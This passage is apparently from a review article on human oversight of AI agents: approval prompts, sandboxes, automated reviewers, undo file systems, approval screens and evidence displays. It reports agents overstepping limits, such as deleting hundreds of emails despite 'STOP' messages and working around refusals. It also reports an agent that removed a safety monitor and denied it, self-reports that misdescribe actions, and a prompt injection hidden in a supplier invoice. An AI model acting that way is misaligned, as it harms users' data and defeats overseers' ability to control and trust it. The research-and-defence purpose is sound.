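The interviews also showed that a refusal can be ambiguous. One participant refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he believed it had found a way to do what he had refused. A user who refuses a request may object only to that command and want the agent to try another, or may object to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean. The distinction matters even more for automated checks, which send the agent to look for another way after every block.

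Overreach can also happen without any refused request. Another participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed others. It had permission to edit those files, but the participant hadn't asked it to.

Experienced users may be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent. Wu and colleagues cite a February 2026 analysis by Anthropic of millions of Claude Code sessions, which found that experienced users let actions run automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), compared with 34% for risky or destructive commands. Prompts about single commands are poorly suited to catching misunderstandings, because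 each command can look reasonable while the agent solves the wrong problem.

Supervision is also tiring, and it works only while someone is watching. An engineer who runs four sessions at once, or leaves an agent working overnight, can't interrupt a bad command in time.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review compares

Codex, by contrast, runs commands by default in a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can typically work only in the current project folder and has no network access. It must ask for approval to do anything beyond that.

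*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users at OpenAI and elsewhere responded to these requests by removing the sandbox, some by writing rules that were far too broad, and some by approving commands they didn't understand. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 to answer the requests in place of users. The table shows what happened to a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI.

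| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent found another way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The sandbox handles most of the actions that need no human decision, and Auto-review handles nearly all the rest.

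The two companies' reviewers differ in what information they receive and how users can overrule them. The Codex details come from *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Sees | The user's messages and standing instructions, and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's actions and visible updates, and results of earlier actions |
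| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | The user can approve a blocked action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

OpenAI's reviewer has more context than Anthropic's. For example, only OpenAI's can see that a job number came from an earlier search. But it also reads text that an attacker or the agent itself may have written. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases of overreach.

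Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because invented examples may be easier to recognise. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is hard to interpret for the same reason that doctors' overrides are. Some refusals were probably false alarms, and others may have caught dangerous actions that a tired user had let through.

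The Trajectory Labs evaluation also covered Codex. Prompt injections succeeded in 19% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with no sandbox or review, and in 5.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode made much less difference for Claude models, which already resisted almost all the attacks without it. Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before publication.

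OpenAI warns that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't protect the files inside, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Isolation and undo instead of approval

A sandbox needs fewer decisions than permission prompts because the user or employer sets the boundary once, and the computer then applies it to every command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes this approach for the three main desktop operating systems. No reviewer has to predict what a command will do, since the operating system limits what the command can reach. OpenAI therefore advises users who get too many review requests to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding a neighbouring folder they often use, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

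The sandbox's boundary is hard to set correctly. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If the boundary is too tight, it blocks legitimate work such as building or testing a program, and the agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind lead users to turn the sandbox off.

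They analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80 of the reports, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. Where the location of the harm was known, 42% of cases involved files outside the project, so even a perfect boundary around the project would have failed to prevent more than half of those cases. Public reports probably overrepresent dramatic losses, and these reports predate the wide use of automated checks, so the shares don't describe the typical session today.

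Among reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that the user couldn't fully recover, and only 31% were easy to repair. Version control didn't help with personal documents or with work that the programmer hadn't saved to it yet.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes at once, judging the actual results instead of whether each command looks safe.

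In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user still had to review them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as with an ordinary file system, and needed less input from the user.

The final review still depends on a person reading the changes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Users could also approve a long list of changed files without fully understanding them. The risk is smaller than with prompts during a task, because the user makes one decision instead of dozens and the original files remain intact until that decision.

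Undo also can't take back a password that an agent has read and sent somewhere, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. The same limit applies to any action with effects outside the computer, such as publishing code, changing a live service or sending a message.

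## Agents that handle email, travel and purchases

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Her screenshots show that she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

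Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In this case, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

### How often a summary loses the instruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software summarised it. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

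In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but after it, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how much the agent's behavior depended on the summary.

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The 100 sessions came from pairing each of 20 runs with five follow-up messages, so they aren't fully independent, but the difference is large. Repeating the instruction in the first message after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had also changed the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, which contradicted the instruction to wait.

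In wider tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues then added a separate program that copies the user's standing instructions and attaches them to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions, but the model still chose the option that broke the instruction in about 4% to 7% of the tests.

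### The model's judgement or a gate in the software

Designers can make an agent ask for approval in two ways. They can rely on the model's judgement, which depends on its training and the instructions still in its context, or they can build a check into the surrounding software that blocks certain actions until the user approves them. If such a check had covered deletion in Yue's account, the agent would have needed her approval to delete her emails even after it lost her instruction.

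The same distinction applies to stopping an agent. Yue's messages asked the model to stop, so they worked only if the model processed and followed them. A stop button that shuts down the program doesn't depend on the model.

A gate's weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which actions it covers. It also doesn't account for permission the user has already given, for example by saying "empty my spam folder". A model can take such context into account, and developers are asking models to do more of this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced changes to the company's public rules for its models in October 2026, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

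Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and seek clarification as needed. It should check with users if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or if an opportunity they might want has come up. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had decided not to send it. It also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or achieving the same result indirectly.

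One change is that users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, meaning consequences of an action beyond the task itself. GPT must still treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules, as Mowshowitz notes. It says that waiting for a person slows down long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. But it also says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile right before a destructive action. The models for timing checks in long tasks rest on similar reasoning.

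Such caution could have helped Yue, because a model doesn't need her instruction to recognise that deleting hundreds of emails is risky. But training doesn't always produce the behaviour that written principles describe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

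### Which actions a gate can recognise

Consumer agents usually stop for payments, messages and logins, but the user can't always tell whether a built-in check or the model's judgement caused the stop. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked before making purchases because OpenAI had trained it to, so it might not always ask. Users had to watch it do some tasks, such as sending emails, and could take over the browser to log in themselves. Anthropic's browser agent, which launched the following month, asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked it from financial websites, a restriction that works whatever the model decides.

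A gate that covers every payment or deletion must recognise those actions across thousands of tools from different companies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a gate to test it. A language model reads each tool's name and description and labels its possible consequences, such as spending or deleting. The user's rules for those consequences then determine whether the tool runs, waits for approval or is blocked.

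The model correctly identified the main action of 90% of 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to develop the system. In a simulation where users had banned a type of action, the gate missed 14% of the tools of that type and wrongly stopped 4% of other tools. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced missed tools to 11% but raised wrongful stops to 7%.

The system would also work poorly in Yue's case. OpenClaw was using typed commands, and a single tool for running commands can both search an inbox and empty it. Yan's model labels the tool, not each command, so both actions would get the same label. The user would have to approve every command or risk letting a deletion through. A gate inside the email service could avoid this, because the service can recognise a deletion however the agent requests it.

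### An experiment with three permission designs

Yan also tested how people use such rules. In August 2026, 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. They saw 18 actions described in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them, including adding a trip to the calendar, booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge or reading the user's private messages.

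Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action:** The assistant asked before all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** An AI model compared each action with the task. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules:** Before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

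| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action did, after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The six-point difference between the other two designs could easily be due to chance. Most required actions went ahead in all three designs, so participants weren't refusing everything.

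In this experiment, the AI reviewer spotted all seven overreaching actions, but the people it asked approved almost half of them. If the software had refused the ten actions it asked about, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions: the airport ride and two harmless deletions. Letting the agent look for another way, as Claude Code's auto mode does, wouldn't help much here, because there is no way to book a ride without spending money.

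### Why people's own rules protected them less

Rules can settle a decision in advance only if the user chooses "never" or "do it automatically". Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. As a result, they still had to make most decisions during the day.

Across the 35 participants, there were 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, and 15 ran under "do it automatically". The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had approved about 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead at a prompt, rather than through an automatic rule.

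Choosing "ask me first" was reasonable because the categories were broad. "Spending money" covered both the ride the user needed and the lounge pass nobody had requested. A participant who chose "never" for everything would have blocked all seven overreaching actions but also six of the 11 required ones. Private information was the exception, since "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful. In that category, 23 of the 35 participants still chose to be asked, though they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

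It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. The table shows how often participants approved each action when asked.

| Overreaching action | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
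| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the gap, but not most of it, could come from who saw the prompts. People who strongly objected to an action may have banned its category, so their refusals don't appear in the last column. For the insurance, 31 of the 35 participants saw the prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all seen it and refused, the approval rate would be 54%, still well above the 35% among people who approved every action.

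Participants who had set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that any action reaching them complied with their rules. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because people who answered 18 prompts refused more overreach than people who answered 11. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations, and Yan doesn't claim to know the cause.

When questioned before the task, some participants said that the assistant should never take certain actions. When 56 similar actions later came up in prompts, they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have found it easier to agree.

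### Whether approving overreach is a mistake

Yan counted an action as overreach if the user's task didn't call for it, even if the user would have liked it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which is free and possibly helpful. Participants approved 32% of the other overreach when each action needed their approval, 40% with model review and 61% with standing rules.

Some of these approvals result from the assistant doing what it should. Under OpenAI's Spec, GPT should check with the user about a new opportunity they might want, and travel insurance could be one. If the user considers the offer and says yes, the purchase becomes part of the task. Approving it is a mistake only if the user didn't understand it or would regret it later. A better experiment would ask people a few days afterwards which purchases they wished they had refused.

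People who send a user private messages also have an interest in whether an agent reads them, and the user can't consent on their behalf.

Participants' sense of control poorly reflected how well a design protected them. They reported high control with all three designs, and none of the ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other two. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys to choose a permission system would have missed the difference in overreach.

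### How much the experiment can show

The groups were small, and the standing-rules group wasn't filled entirely by random assignment. Only 16 of the first 94 participants who met the study's criteria had used standing rules, and Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone. The later recruits didn't create the result, because standing rules did even worse in the original random sample, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action.

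If participants were equally likely to get each design, a group as small as 16 of the 94 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. People may have been more likely to abandon the version that made them set rules first. Those who stayed could have been more patient, or more willing to agree to things, than participants in the other groups.

The setting also limits how far the results apply. Participants had no real money or messages at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than a well-made agent would attempt. When bad requests are that common, people have a reason to read each prompt. The professional testers who supervised a coding agent saw only one dangerous command per session and missed most of them, though technical commands are also harder to judge than a request for a lounge pass.

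A single day is too short to show how much time rules save. Participants who set rules spent about 31 seconds doing so, which they wouldn't have to repeat, and about 98 seconds answering prompts. If a second day went the same way, they would spend only the 98 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action. Over months, both that saving and approval fatigue could matter more to users than they did in the experiment.

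Yan suggests narrower rules based on what the user has already approved. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule for that person and continue to ask about everyone else. Before the user picks "ask me first", the interface could also show examples of the prompts to expect. For actions that are easy to reverse, the assistant could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it would have been dangerous for Yue, who was away from her computer when the deletions began.

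### Approval screens that show the consequence

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse.

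The proposed screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the approval buttons, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction.

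The facts come from a monitor that records what the agent does, not from the agent's explanation. When the agent creates a file, the monitor assumes that it may contain something from every source the agent used:

$$\text{origins}(\text{new file}) \supseteq \text{origins}(\text{input}_1) \cup \text{origins}(\text{input}_2) \cup \dots$$

The monitor tracks where data came from, so private data keeps its history when the agent copies or renames it. But a file of totals comes from the raw invoices too, so the monitor must also check what the agent did to the data. If records are missing, it reports the action's safety as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

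The monitor also stores the user's restriction outside the conversation, so the approval screen can still show the restriction if a summary of the conversation omits it, as happened to Yue.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
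|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens, the log and the consequence screen, contained the same facts, so the difference between them reflects how those facts were organised. After adjustment, volunteers approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence screen than with the log, but the result is compatible with anything from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. They also decided about five seconds faster.

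The consequence screen made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, although the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The new screen takes about 17 seconds longer than a short description. Yan's standing rules design has about 11 prompts a day, so the new screen would add about three minutes daily. Users might accept this for payments and private data but start skimming if the same screen appeared before every calendar entry. A request to send a harmless file could use a shorter prompt, provided the monitor had a complete record of where the file came from.

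### Using the same monitor as a gate

The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences, but in practice the monitor has to find the consequences itself. In a separate test with scripted cases, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. At those rates, if 1 action in 1,000 were a violation, about 2% of alerts would be real. The study used an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, so it couldn't test how people would respond when nearly all alerts are false.

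Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They tested two small AI models, each on 120 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. With blocking, the total number of forbidden actions the agents carried out fell from 110 to 13, and the number of harmless tasks they completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Larger models may resist more of the attacks on their own, in which case blocking would prevent fewer forbidden actions.

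Blocking worked less well when the monitor had incomplete records. It caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and the agents completed 77% of harmless tasks because the gate also blocked actions it couldn't assess. This is a serious problem for consumer agents, which work across email providers, shops and airlines that don't share their records.

Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate block clear violations and ask the user about actions the monitor can't assess, noting what information is missing. The user may know the answer, for example because they made the attached file. But a screen can be wrong without indicating that anything is missing, and users who have come to trust its summaries may not open the evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing this next by giving people deliberately false summaries and counting how many they catch.

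## Displays that help people check an agent's work

An approval screen appears before an agent acts, so someone has to be there to answer it. Many people delegate a task so they can do something else, and would rather check the result once the agent has finished. Displays designed for this later check annotate or organise the record of the agent's work, and the user accepts the result, corrects it or starts again.

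In one recorded run, a web agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com applied the student filter and sorted the listings by price, but it searched Highland Park, a small city surrounded by Detroit. If the agent replies with only an address, the user sees no sign of the mistake.

### Logs, summaries and source links

A full log of an agent's steps includes its mistakes, but they are hard to find among the other steps. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through the logs of 96 web tasks and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the answer. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only about 3 of them (25%) were needed for checking. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading homepages and failed attempts. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants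 missed small but consequential errors when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps.

An agent's written report is quicker to read, but the agent is describing its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical report referred to about 1 action in 11, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Reports are partly meant to leave things out, but those on sessions that later needed human correction covered about as much as the others, so users can't tell that a session went wrong from how much its report leaves out. Reports also drifted towards the agent's stated plan as its actions departed from that plan. A user who remembers the plan may therefore find the report familiar and reassuring even though the agent did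 something different.

Source links let the user check an answer against something the agent didn't write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the chatbot.

| What the chatbot's response contained | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
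|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong short answers were more convincing than the right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree with an answer more often, whether or not it was correct. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, which limits how much links can help.

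Links are also less useful for checking a web agent because they often open a page without the agent's location, filters or sorting. The user in the Detroit example would have to repeat the search to find out what went wrong.

### How HANSEL selects and restores the evidence

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to show only the pages that the agent's answer rests on, in the state in which the agent saw them. It works in three stages:

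1. HANSEL converts the log into a list of steps. Each step records what was on the page, the agent's reasoning, its action and the page's address. Consecutive steps at the same address count as one page.
2. A language model reads the question, the answer and the steps. It selects the pages that led to the answer, leaving out abandoned plans and pages that failed to load, and picks the text or settings to highlight.
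3. HANSEL opens the live pages and repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling. It highlights the evidence in red.

In the Detroit example, the user would see "Highland Park" highlighted in the search box. They could correct the location on the same page and keep the student filter and the sorting.

The researchers tested HANSEL's selection against their own marking of the 96 tasks, in which 211 of 497 pages were evidence. HANSEL selected 227 pages, of which 80.2% were evidence (the precision), and found 86.3% of all the evidence pages (the recall). It therefore included about 45 unnecessary pages and missed about 29 necessary ones. An unnecessary page wastes a few seconds, but a missing page is more serious because the user may not know that anything is missing.

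An empty display can be informative, though. In one task, an agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from general knowledge without looking it up, so the display had no evidence page to show.

Even perfect recall would cover only what the agent used. If a cheaper apartment was on a page the agent never opened, that page wouldn't count as evidence. The user would have to think to look for it, although the live page makes looking easier.

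### Faster checking without clearly better accuracy

Zhang and colleagues then asked 14 people to check an agent's answers to eight tasks. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. Both displays gave access to the full log.

| | HANSEL | Source links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the final answer was correct | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
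| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 2.89 | 4.39 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |
| Correct final answers | 46 of 56 (82.1%) | 42 of 56 (75.0%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 27 of 28 (96.4%) | 25 of 28 (89.3%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 17 of 28 (60.7%) |

HANSEL cut the time taken by 22% and clearly reduced effort. The difference in accuracy came from only four answers and wasn't statistically significant. In the researchers' model, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with HANSEL, but the result is compatible with anything from about half the odds without it to more than seven times those odds.

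The rise in confidence is a concern because participants still gave a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 cases where the agent had been wrong. Some checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had done them correctly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People again felt more confident, and they found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

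The study can't show how people would use HANSEL at home. Participants knew a researcher was watching and had asked them to submit correct answers. They also had a strong reason to check, because half of the agent's answers were wrong. If the agent erred only once in 50 tasks, users might stop opening the evidence. The recorded tasks were also short, and selecting evidence from a run of 250 steps could be much harder.

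How people use the evidence may matter as much as which evidence they see. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 people checked an agent's finished work. They judged it correctly in 1 of 10 sessions when they looked only at the output, in 4 of 8 when they looked at the output and the agent's steps separately, and in 17 of 23 when they compared the two. Participants chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

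It is still unclear whether showing people evidence from a coding agent's log stops them from approving faulty changes. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which reviewers would see the changed code alone, the full log or selected evidence.

### Marking the parts most likely to be wrong

A display can also mark doubtful parts of the result itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so the easiest design highlights the tokens with low probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of AI-written code, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none, with up to ten minutes for each.

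| Highlighted tokens | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens that programmers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% | – |
| Low probability | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% | 26% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the predicted edits were highlighted than when the probabilities were, but their advantage over programmers with no highlighting was only borderline significant. The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant.

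Token probabilities mislead people about errors because they measure how predictable a token is, not whether it is correct. A model choosing a name for a variable has many good options, so each has a low probability. The model can also assign a high probability to a wrong token.

The predicted edits were based on corrections that nine other programmers had already made to the same code. The display highlighted whatever at least four of the six who worked on each piece had changed. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Even with this advantage, the highlights were incomplete. In one piece of code, the only highlight was on an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in one situation that the tests didn't cover.

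Highlighting can also make people doubt good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested 400 people on law-school reasoning questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. On the reasoning questions, highlighting uncertain words made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also tended to reject more correct advice. A plain reminder to verify the answer worked better because it helped people respond to both correct and wrong advice, but only on the reasoning questions. Each participant answered just four questions, so the experiment can't show whether people would start to ignore the reminder.

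### Making people think before they see the answer

If people accept an AI's answer without much thought, a designer can delay the answer until they have thought about the question themselves. The German breast screening software withheld its warning until the radiologist had made a decision.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of a display with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Depending on the version, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table combines the three versions.

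| | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Delaying the suggestion reduced overreliance, but people who saw wrong suggestions still did much worse than people who had no AI. The delay made no clear difference to overall accuracy. An improvement of 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. Participants must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, scoring about 67% instead of 72%. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, delaying the suggestion would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

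Participants rated the delayed versions as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, so user ratings would be a poor guide, as in Yan's experiment. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement when the AI was wrong.

Newer experiments have tried the idea with language models. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and others considered what would happen if a key step changed. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. People considered the "what if" questions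 more helpful, though these reduced overreliance less. Asking both kinds of questions brought no further benefit.

In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day week. In one group, the chatbot wouldn't write any text until the participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. A comparison group waited equally long for text, whatever they had written. Without AI help, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, half of which were flawed. The first group found errors about as accurately as the comparison group, but faster. They spent longer writing than people with an unrestricted chatbot, but their total time was similar. The researchers recruited the comparison group later instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

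### Whether agents weaken the people who check them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents as currently designed weakens the abilities people need to check the agents' work.

An overseer has to divide their attention between their own goal and the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Because most steps are fine, people take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, studied developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Overseers' skills may also fade over time. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

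Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward confident, oversimplified reports. Users are less likely to check those reports carefully, so the next round of approvals is even less informative.

They propose changes both to the software and to the workplaces that use it:

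| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say which assumption their approval depends on |
| Which decisions reach people | Related changes arrive together, and software handles checks that need no judgement |
| Measuring the checking | Managers plant known errors, or watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant |
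| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload | Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Roles | Reviewers don't benefit from approving, and have no targets for output |

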